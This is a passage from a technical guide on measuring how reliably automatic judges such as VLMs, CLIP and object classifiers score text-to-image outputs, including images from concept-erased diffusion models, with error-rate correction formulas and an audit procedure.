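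Most of the improvement comes from the VLM used to compute the score. On GenAI-Bench, DEPICT beats VQAScore by 0.002 with the smaller Qwen model and by 0.022 with the larger one. A newer VLM isn't always better. Replacing VQAScore's original model with Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its correlation on TIFA160, and Qwen3.8-27B did worse than Qwen3.5-27B on all three sets. A researcher who updates the judge should therefore compare its scores with people's judgments again.

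### Asking a judge to confirm absence

DSG and Soft-TIFA usually count only "yes" as the right answer to their questions. This fails for a prompt like "a street without a church", since the right answer to "Is there a church?" is "no".

DEPICT solves this by having the VLM answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the caption alone. Let $p^v$ and $p^t$ be the probabilities of "yes" from the image and the caption, and $\bar p^v$ and $\bar p^t$ the probabilities of "no". The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

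$$a=p^v p^t+\bar p^v\,\bar p^t$$

Suppose that the caption alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, and that "yes" and "no" always add up to one.

| Image | "Yes" from the image | Score if only "yes" counts | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street with no church | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Street with a church | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

DEPICT then averages the scores over all questions, giving more weight to those the caption clearly answers. The final score is the mean of this average and VQAScore.

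Ramos and colleagues tested the rule on NegBench, which has 5,914 real photographs with four captions each, many of them describing something as absent. The judge must score the correct caption highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the same questions and VLM, counting only "yes" answers succeeded 19% of the time, and the agreement rule 88%. The improvement therefore comes from fixing the scoring rule, not from the VLM becoming better at noticing what is missing. VQAScore already reached 85%, because its single question includes the negation.

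Negation can also be a problem when automatic judges score generated images. On GenAI-Bench prompts with a negation, Soft-TIFA's scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for VQAScore and 0.60 for DEPICT.

The simplest way to avoid negation in an erasure test is to ask the VLM "Is there a church in this image?" and count the "no" answers. The count still depends on whether the VLM detects the object correctly. For one NegBench photograph without a bottle, the VLM gave a probability of about 0.7 that there was one, and DEPICT ranked the correct caption third out of four.

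### How GenEval fell behind

A judge that agreed with people a few years ago may not agree with them on images from newer generators. GenEval, which uses an object detector and CLIP, matched human judgement on 83% of images when it came out in 2023. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight generators. Each generator produced one image for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. The six generators trained to use longer prompts also produced a second set from longer versions of the same prompts. Three people judged each image, for 23,226 annotations.

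The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval accepted and the percentage that the majority of people accepted, for seven of the generators and the original prompts. The last column gives the percentage for a hypothetical judge that classifies 85% of images correctly, whether or not they match the prompt.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Hypothetical judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | +2.4 | 44.8 |
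| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | −3.1 | 54.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | −7.4 | 68.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | −10.1 | 66.2 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | −8.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | −11.0 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | −17.7 | 80.2 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap benchmark drift and attribute it to newer images being increasingly unlike the detector's training images. The 17.7 points are the difference between two rates, so they understate the share of misjudged images if some wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out.

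Better generators would widen the gap even if GenEval's reliability had stayed the same. A judge's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections roughly cancel when about half of the images are correct, but nearly every error is a wrong rejection when almost all of them are. With constant reliability, the hypothetical judge reproduces about 13 of the 17.7 points for Gemini. But constant reliability doesn't account for GenEval ranking Gemini below Bagel when people ranked Gemini first, so the detector probably became less reliable on some newer images.

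VLM judges may also drift, becoming less accurate on newer generators. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three generations of Qwen VLMs and measured how often a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one. Each VLM did well on generators released before it and progressively worse on those released after it. Soft-TIFA's performance fell less, possibly because questions about single parts of an image are easier to answer. Later generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would be harder for any judge to detect.

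### Agreement by kind of concept

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of 2,400 images in eight categories. No score was best in every category.

| Category | Best score | Its rank correlation | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score | 0.772 | 0.678 | 0.282 |
| Shape | ImageReward | 0.520 | 0.405 | 0.291 |
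| Texture | ImageReward | 0.734 | 0.701 | 0.535 |
| Position in the picture (left, right) | VQAScore | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| Position in depth (in front, behind) | DSG | 0.427 | 0.339 | 0.315 |
| Other relations, such as holding | HPS | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.439 |
| Number of objects | TIFA | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| Complex prompts | VQAScore | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.276 |

DA Score is computed from questions about each object and its attributes, while ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's preferences between images. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods from the same period, so the exact ranking of the metrics may not hold for current generators. VQAScore is a reasonable default because its correlation with people's judgments was within 0.12 of the highest in every category, though a gap of 0.12 is large when the correlation is only 0.4.

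Newer VLMs show a similar pattern. In the human check of UniGenBench++, Gemini was right in 90% of cases for style and 89% for attributes such as colour and material, but in only 80% for logical reasoning. Wang and colleagues also sorted Gemini's 168 disagreements with people by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Several conditions or a logical combination | 28.6% |
| Ambiguous position, relation or action | 24.4% |
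| Borderline visual evidence | 21.4% |
| Text in the image | 13.1% |
| Subjective or vague requirement | 12.5% |

Agreement is particularly poor for actions. On GenEval 2 prompts with verbs such as "chasing", people judged that four leading generators got the action right 65% of the time, while Soft-TIFA gave them an average score of 31%. A researcher who relied on that judge to find the components that produce "chasing" could miss many images in which the action is visible.

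### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A judge whose scores correlate highly with people's can still regularly overlook particular mistakes. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, looked for such mistakes by editing one error into a good image, such as a wrong colour or a shadow that points towards the light. Annotators confirmed 1,844 edits that should lower an image's score. Four leading VLMs from early 2026 then judged the originals and the edited versions.

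When the VLMs scored images one at a time, the error did not change the score in 32% to 56% of cases, depending on the VLM and its instructions. They failed to prefer the original in 18% to 36% of cases when they saw it together with the version containing the error. Violations of physics or common sense were the hardest to catch. Asking for separate scores on aspects such as completeness helped, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. Sometimes a VLM mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

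Even these figures may overstate how reliable single scores are. With the simplest instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its score for 54% of images with an error, but also for 45% of images with a harmless edit, so many of the changes may have been noise.

In side-by-side comparisons of images with harmless edits, the VLMs rated the two versions equally good in only 11% to 35% of cases. If a researcher asks which of two images looks more like a church, a VLM will often pick one even if the intervention had no relevant effect.

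Khan and colleagues asked for judgments of overall quality, which is harder to judge than whether a picture contains a church. Their results are therefore more reason for caution about rubrics and grades than about yes/no questions on a single object.

### Errors that differ between groups

An average over all images can hide the fact that a judge works well for some cultures or groups of people and badly for others. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries rate 3,637 images of greetings, family life, religion and similar subjects in their own countries. The best automatic score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with their ratings of how well an image matched its prompt, compared with 0.38 between the raters themselves.

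The raters also considered things the prompt left unstated. A picture of a Hindu wedding, for instance, should include a sacred fire and a priest. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the raters' comments concerned something the prompt named. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most of the rest concerned missing customs, clothing or settings. A judge that checks a picture only against the words of the prompt would probably miss more of what raters in Japan and Iran noticed. But the correlations combine all ten countries, so they don't show whether the judges did worse for any one country.

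Telling GPT-4o to consider unstated expectations raised its correlation with people's judgments only from 0.30 to 0.32. Training a VLM on human preferences and ratings made a bigger difference, raising its correlation from 0.17 to 0.31.

Unequal error rates across groups can create a false effect in a concept test. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of male doctors and 75% of female doctors, and an intervention changes the generated doctors from 90% men to 50% men. The measured rate for "doctor" falls from 93% to 85%, even though every image still shows a doctor. When the concept involves people, the researcher should calculate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately by gender, age and skin colour. The same applies to objects that look different from place to place, such as churches.

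### The case for automatic judges

Automatic judges allow experiments that would be too expensive with people. Wang and colleagues analysed 1.9 million judgements of about 410,000 images. DEPICT needs about half a second per image on one GPU, and VQAScore about a tenth of a second. Wang and colleagues estimate that ranking their ten generators reliably from human answers takes 600 to 800 cases, or 3,000 to 4,000 individual judgements.

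An open model with fixed settings should give nearly the same answers next year, whereas a new group of raters may apply a different standard. People often disagree, especially about subjective questions. In UniGenBench++, Gemini was least accurate on the kinds of requirement that people disagreed about most, so some of its errors concern cases without a clear answer.

But human disagreement doesn't account for all the errors. A single person agreed with the majority of the other four in 94.8% of cases, while Gemini agreed with the majority of all five in 86%. The comparison slightly favours the person because it leaves out cases where the other four were tied. Repeatability also has a drawback, because asking the same VLM again will mostly repeat its mistakes, whereas asking several people can cancel out individual errors.

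### Which judge to trust

The evidence supports different degrees of trust for different concepts, assuming a recent VLM and ordinary images.

| Concept | Judge | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Common object, colour, material or broad style | Yes/no question to a VLM | For concept rates, once people have checked a sample |
| Number or position of objects | Separate question for each part of the prompt | For large differences; people should check small ones |
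| Action or interaction | People | VLM scores only as a first filter |
| Several conditions at once | Separate question for each condition | More than a single overall answer |
| Small visual flaw or violation of physics | Side-by-side comparison by a VLM, then people | For finding candidates; a preference alone isn't evidence of a flaw |
| Custom, ritual or traditional dress | People who know the culture | VLMs only for details that the question names |

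CLIPScore isn't a good first choice for any of these because it agrees only weakly with people on individual images. An object detector is still useful for familiar objects and exact positions if someone has recently compared its judgments with people's on images from the generator being studied.

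## Judging images from altered models, and correcting for error

A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary images can be much less reliable on images from an altered model. Wei and colleagues measured the difference when choosing a classifier for the objects in their EMMA benchmark.

### Three classifiers, before and after erasure

They compared three candidates against labels they had assigned by hand: ML-Decoder, a multi-label classifier trained on the COCO object categories; ShareGPT4V, an early VLM that writes long captions; and CLIP, with a similarity threshold of 0.265.

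The altered models were copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD, UCE or MACE had erased the concept of a bicycle, a backpack, a cat or a fire hydrant. Wei and colleagues took 50 random images for each combination of method and object, 600 in all, and labelled the objects in them. For comparison, they generated 50 images of each object with the unmodified model.

They scored each classifier by the Jaccard index, which measures how far its set of labels $L_P$ overlaps with the set that people assigned, $L_{GT}$:

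$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{|L_P\cap L_{GT}|}{|L_P\cup L_{GT}|}$$

If people see a cat and a bench, and the classifier reports a cat, a bench and a dog, the score is 2/3.

| Classifier | Unmodified model | After ESD | After UCE | After MACE | Average after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Decoder | 0.970 | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.681 | 0.678 |
| CLIP | 0.965 | 0.519 | 0.515 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| ShareGPT4V | 1.000 | 0.395 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.368 |

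ShareGPT4V made no errors on images from the unmodified model, but it was the worst of the three judges on images from every altered model. A researcher who had tested the judges only on ordinary images would have chosen it.

Part of the drop comes from a difference in prompts rather than from the alteration. The unmodified model received only prompts that name the object, such as "an image of a cat". The altered models also received descriptions that avoid the name, which can produce busier or vaguer scenes that are harder to label. Running the descriptions on the unmodified model as well would have separated the two effects.

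The Jaccard index itself may add to the drop. In a plain picture of a cat, a classifier scores 1 if it reports only the cat. MACE redirects erased objects to "sky", so some of its pictures may contain no COCO object. For those pictures, one false label gives a score of 0, and if the classifier correctly reports nothing, the formula gives 0/0 and needs an extra rule.

The Jaccard index also covers every object in the picture. A classifier could label every cat correctly and still score lower because it mislabels benches, so a score of 0.678 doesn't show how often ML-Decoder was wrong about the erased object. Wei and colleagues chose ML-Decoder as the best of the three classifiers and used it for EMMA's object results, including the 1.4% for MACE when the prompt names the object. Correcting that figure would require ML-Decoder's detection and false-alarm rates for the erased object, which the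 index doesn't provide.

### How altered images mislead a judge

An intervention may turn a clear church into a building with half a steeple, or a church in a flat, smeared style, rather than into a clear street. People may still recognise the church when a classifier trained on good photographs doesn't, and these misses lower the detection rate. Xiahou and colleagues show examples in which a classifier gives similar results for images with visibly different amounts of the erased concept, but they don't count how often this happens.

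Neighbouring concepts can raise the false-alarm rate. In EMMA, UCE redirects each object to a broader category, such as "cat" to "animal". The result could be a furry animal between a cat and a dog, which a judge may label a cat when people wouldn't. Near misses also affect the scores for concepts that should survive. After ESD, UCE or MACE erased apples, prompts for an orange tended to produce orange-coloured pictures without the features of the fruit. A judge that relies heavily on colour could count these as oranges, which would understate the damage.

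Collapsed images cause a problem that correcting for the detector's errors can't fix. If an intervention turns every image into noise, a nudity detector will correctly find no nudity, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the intervention removed only nudity.

### A separate grade for missing subjects

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) give collapse its own grade in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Their erasure method, EBSG, steers the denoiser away from harmful content without changing any weights. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, assigns each image one of four grades. The last column below adapts their nudity rubric to churches.

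| Grade | Nudity | Churches |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | No person | No recognisable building |
| Safe | A fully covered person | A building that is clearly not a church |
| Partial | Some exposure, such as swimwear | Some features of a church, such as a steeple |
| Full | Explicit nudity | A clear church |

Kil and colleagues count both "safe" and "partial" as successful erasure. That may suit a safety filter, but a test of components should count them separately, because a church that is still partly visible hasn't been removed.

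The extra grade can change which method looks best. The table shows results on Ring-A-Bell, a set of 79 prompts designed to make erased models produce nudity. Kil and colleagues scored the same images with their rubric and with NudeNet at a high confidence threshold of 0.8. RECE is an erasure method that edits weights directly.

| Method | NudeNet: unsafe | VLM: full | VLM: safe or partial | VLM: not relevant |
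|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.3% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 3.8% |
| ESD | 35.4% | 13.9% | 78.5% | 7.6% |
| RECE | 8.9% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| EBSG | 11.4% | 2.5% | 96.2% | 1.3% |

RECE does slightly better than EBSG by NudeNet's count, but the VLM graded 36 of RECE's 79 images "not relevant", meaning that it found no person in them. That grade covers both noise and coherent pictures of something else, so a researcher who wants to know how often the model broke down should split it in two.

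Kil and colleagues also compared the VLM's grades with people's. Twenty volunteers graded images of eight kinds of harmful content, and 328 images received at least three votes. The VLM's grade matched the most common human grade for 62.2% of these images. Merging "safe" and "partial" into one grade raised agreement to 82.6%, ranging from 93.0% for sexual content to 70.0% for harassment. Readers can work out the full table of counts from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

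| Most common human grade | VLM: full | VLM: safe or partial | VLM: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 32 | 2 | 0 | 34 |
| Safe or partial | 51 | 160 | 0 | 211 |
| Not relevant | 2 | 2 | 79 | 83 |

The VLM detected missing subjects very well, identifying 79 of the 83 cases and never using that grade wrongly. However, it graded far too many images as full violations. It detected 32 of the 34 real ones (94%) but also gave that grade to 53 of the other 294 images (18%). As a result, it reported full violations in 25.9% of the images, while people found them in 10.4%.

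The images came from unmodified Stable Diffusion, EBSG and another steering method. The study pools all three sets, so it can't show whether the VLM was less accurate on the steered images.

### Replacing the classifier with a VLM

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, argue for dropping classifiers altogether. TILDE is an erasure method that retrains a small add-on to make images of a concept less likely, and its evaluation asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B yes/no questions. George and colleagues give three reasons for the choice:

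- An ImageNet classifier has no labels for most of what people want to erase, such as Brad Pitt, Pikachu or Monet's style.
- The style classifier supplied with UnlearnCanvas, a popular benchmark, learned from that benchmark's own pictures. Its "Van Gogh" images differ from the real paintings in colour, brushwork and composition, so the classifier can be wrong about a picture that looks like a real Van Gogh.
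- Classifiers trained on photographs do worse on generated images, which can have unnaturally smooth backgrounds or odd lighting.

The first reason is decisive for any concept outside the classifier's list. The other two are claims about accuracy, and the evidence for them is thin. George and colleagues compared the judges on images from the original Stable Diffusion and found the VLM's answers closer to their own inspection, but they give no error rates. In EMMA's check, the judge that did best on the original model did worst after erasure, so a comparison on the original model isn't enough. That judge was an older VLM writing captions. A newer one answering a direct question may well do better, but someone still has to measure its accuracy on images from altered models.

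Asking a VLM a yes/no question doesn't solve the problem of collapse either, because a collapsed model can still get a perfect removal score. In George and colleagues' tests on artistic styles, MACE had a removal score of 1.00, but the VLM found the requested concept in only 3% of images for related prompts and 1% for unrelated ones, so the model could hardly draw anything it was asked for. In Wei and colleagues' tests, MACE kept other styles at 62.4%, compared with 67.5% before erasure, so the collapse probably came from the way George and colleagues set up or trained it.

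### Correcting the measured rate

After measuring a judge's errors on the right kind of image, researchers can correct the concept rate with simple arithmetic. The method comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described in 1978 how to use an imperfect screening test to estimate the share of a population that has a disease. Here the images are the population, and the judge is the test.

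Let $t$ be the true concept rate, $m$ the measured rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The judge accepts a share $d$ of the images with the concept and a share $f$ of the images without it:

$$m=d\,t+f\,(1-t)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$t=\frac{m-f}{d-f}$$

As an invented example, suppose a judge labels 80% of the unmodified model's images as churches, and 20% of the altered model's. On the unmodified model's images, the judge recognizes 95% of churches and mistakes 5% of other images for churches. An audit of the altered model's images finds the same false-alarm rate, but the judge recognizes only 65% of the churches because many are distorted.

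| Images | Measured | Detection | False alarms | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 80% | 95% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Altered model, with the unmodified model's error rates | 20% | 95% | 5% | 16.7% |
| Altered model, with its own error rates | 20% | 65% | 5% | 25.0% |

Here, correcting with the wrong error rates gives a worse estimate than not correcting. The uncorrected figure of 20% is 5 points too low, and the 16.7% from the wrong rates is more than 8 points too low. Counting images confirms the last row. If 125 of 500 images show a church, the judge accepts about 81 of them and about 19 of the other 375, for a total of 100, or 20% of all the images.

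The first equation also shows what happens when a judge makes the same errors on two sets of images. The difference between the measured rates is then

$$m_1-m_2=(d-f)(t_1-t_2)$$

For any judge that is better than chance but imperfect, $d-f$ lies between 0 and 1. If the judge's error rates are the same for both sets of images, its errors therefore make a real difference look smaller but can't create a false one.

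This helps in interpreting the swap experiment by Yamamoto and colleagues, which used GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge. The success rate for the 32 top-ranked components was 74 points higher than for random ones. If the VLM's error rates were similar on both sets, the true gap is at least as large as the measured one. Only very different error rates could produce a gap that large if there were no real difference, so the ranking almost certainly does better than chance. The exact success rates and smaller gaps between methods are less certain.

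### How precise the corrected rate is

A corrected rate is less precise than it looks, because $m$, $d$ and $f$ all come from samples. A small error in one of them changes the estimate by that error multiplied by the slope of the formula:

$$\frac{\partial t}{\partial m}=\frac{1}{d-f},\qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial d}=-\frac{t}{d-f},\qquad \frac{\partial t}{\partial f}=-\frac{1-t}{d-f}$$

A share $p$ estimated from $n$ independent images has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. If the three samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by its squared slope. With $N$ scored images, $n_1$ audited images that show the concept and $n_0$ that don't, the standard error is

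$$\text{SE}(t)\approx\frac{1}{d-f}\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}+\frac{t^2\,d(1-d)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-t)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

For the altered model, let $N=500$ and $n_1=n_0=100$.

| Source of error | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 0.20 × 0.80 / 500 | 0.000320 |
| Detection rate | 0.25² × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100 | 0.000142 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.75² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 100 | 0.000267 |
| Sum | | 0.000729 |

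The square root of the sum is 0.027, and dividing by 0.60 gives a standard error of 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 34%.

Generating more images helps only a little, because even with an unlimited number, the audit alone would leave a standard error of 3.4 points. Extra human labels are more useful on images without a church. Doubling the labels on those images to 200 reduces the standard error to 4.1 points, while doubling the labels on images with a church reduces it to 4.3.

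### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by $d-f$, so it greatly magnifies errors when the judge is barely better than guessing. If a judge detects 30% of churches ($d = 0.3$) and has a false-alarm rate of 20% ($f = 0.2$), an error of 1 point in the measured rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. If $d$ and $f$ are equal, the judge's answers give no information about the concept and the formula is undefined.

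This correction can also give impossible results. If the measured rate is below the false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. In Kil and colleagues' results, the VLM found full nudity in 2.5% of EBSG's images on Ring-A-Bell. Their human study gives a detection rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 18%, which would make the corrected rate −20%. That false-alarm rate doesn't apply to these images, because it pools eight kinds of content and the VLM disagreed with people on only 3 of the 43 sexual images. Error rates have to come from the same concept and the same kind of image as the rate they correct.

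A slightly negative result can also be due to chance, in which case the researcher should report zero together with the interval. However, the simple formula for the standard error works poorly near 0% and 100%. If an audit of 100 images without a church turns up no false alarms, the formula gives a standard error of zero for the false-alarm rate, even though the true rate could easily be as high as 3%. An interval designed for small counts, such as Wilson's, avoids this problem for the audited rates.

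Very low measured rates are often robust even without an exact correction. In the church experiment with CAD, ResNet-50 classified 8 of the altered model's 500 images (1.6%) as churches. If the true rate were 20%, ResNet-50 would have recognised at most 8% of the churches. That is possible if the cut moved most of them into a neighbouring class such as "monastery". Checking the 492 rejected images by eye would take a few hours and show whether this had happened.

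### Counting by hand

Auditing an altered model can require people to label many more images than the audit's sample size. If a quarter of the model's 500 images show a church, people have to look at about 400 of them to find 100 churches, which is nearly as much work as counting all 500 by hand.

For a single intervention, there is a simpler way to use the labels. People label a random sample of the scored images, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human and automatic answers to the measured rate:

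$$\hat t=m+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-j_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if people find the concept in image $i$ and 0 if they don't, and $j_i$ is the judge's answer in the same form. Suppose people find a church in 50 of 200 random images and the judge finds one in 40. The difference is 5 percentage points, so the estimate for all 500 images is 20% + 5% = 25%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It is also the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods for combining a few human labels with many automatic ones.

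With the error rates in the example, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 points when using only the 200 human labels. A judge that misses a third of the churches therefore adds very little to a test of one intervention.

The Rogan–Gladen formula is more useful for a long series of tests. A researcher who scores 50 sets of components can't label 200 images from each, but can measure $d$ and $f$ on a pooled sample and apply them to every set. This assumes that the images are similar enough to share error rates. They probably aren't if the series runs from cutting ten weights to cutting ten thousand, so it is safer to measure $d$ and $f$ separately at both ends and in the middle.

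### Running the audit

1. Write down what counts before anyone sees the images. For churches, the rule should cover chapels, ruins, distant steeples and buildings with only some of the features. It helps to let people answer "unclear" and then calculate the rate twice, once with these images counted as churches and once without them.

2. Draw images at random from the unmodified model, the altered model and the control with random components. Picking clear examples would make the judge look better than it is. The control needs its own error rates because random cuts also distort pictures, often in a different way.

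3. Mix the images and hide where they came from. The people labelling them shouldn't see the prompt or the judge's answer either, since anyone who knows that the prompt was "a church" is more likely to see one in a blur.

4. Have at least three people label each image, and ask two questions: whether the concept is present, and whether the picture is sound, damaged or unrecognisable. The first answer gives the error rates. The second separates a removed concept from a broken model. The share of images on which people disagree is worth reporting too, because no judge can be expected to settle those.

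5. Calculate the detection and false-alarm rates separately for each of the three sources. If the researcher used some labelled images to choose the judge's threshold or the wording of its question, the error rates must come from others. Otherwise they will look too good.

6. Score everything with a second judge of another kind, such as a classifier if the first was a VLM. Two VLMs may share training data and make the same mistakes. Images on which the judges disagree are good candidates for extra human labels, but these hand-picked images must stay out of the error rates, since they are harder than average.

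7. Calculate the uncertainty by prompt and seed, not by image.

The sixth step matters most when a method has already used the judge. SGF, which Kil and colleagues also tested, relies on NudeNet during generation. On the 151 prompts in P4DN, NudeNet flagged only 6.0% of the images from SAFREE combined with SGF, the lowest rate of any method. The VLM graded 25.8% of the same images as full nudity. The VLM's false alarms or the high threshold for NudeNet could explain some of that gap. But a method guided by a detector can also avoid whatever the detector responds to while leaving nudity that people would still see. TILDE has a milder version of this problem because it uses the same CLIP model to suppress the concept and to measure how well images match their prompts. Its main removal score, however, comes from a VLM not used in training.

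The last step can change the interval considerably. Images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so 500 images contain less information than 500 independent ones. With $k$ images per prompt and a correlation of $r$ between them, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)r$$

If the 500 images come from 25 prompts with 20 seeds each, and $r$ is 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The images are then worth about 172 independent ones, and the standard error of the corrected rate rises from 4.5 to 6.1 points. In practice, the researcher can find an interval without knowing $r$ by using a bootstrap, which draws 25 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the images of each one, recalculates the rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the resulting rates gives the interval. If all prompts share the same 20 seeds, the bootstrap should resample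 the seeds as well, because some seeds give better pictures than others whatever the prompt. The audited images should be resampled in the same way if several come from one prompt.

The published result should include the measured and corrected rates with their intervals, the audit counts behind $d$ and $f$ for each source, and the share of damaged images. It should also give the judge's exact version, its threshold or the full wording of its question, and, if the judge is a commercial model that its owner can change, the date of the run. If the images and human labels are public too, anyone can rescore the images with a better judge.
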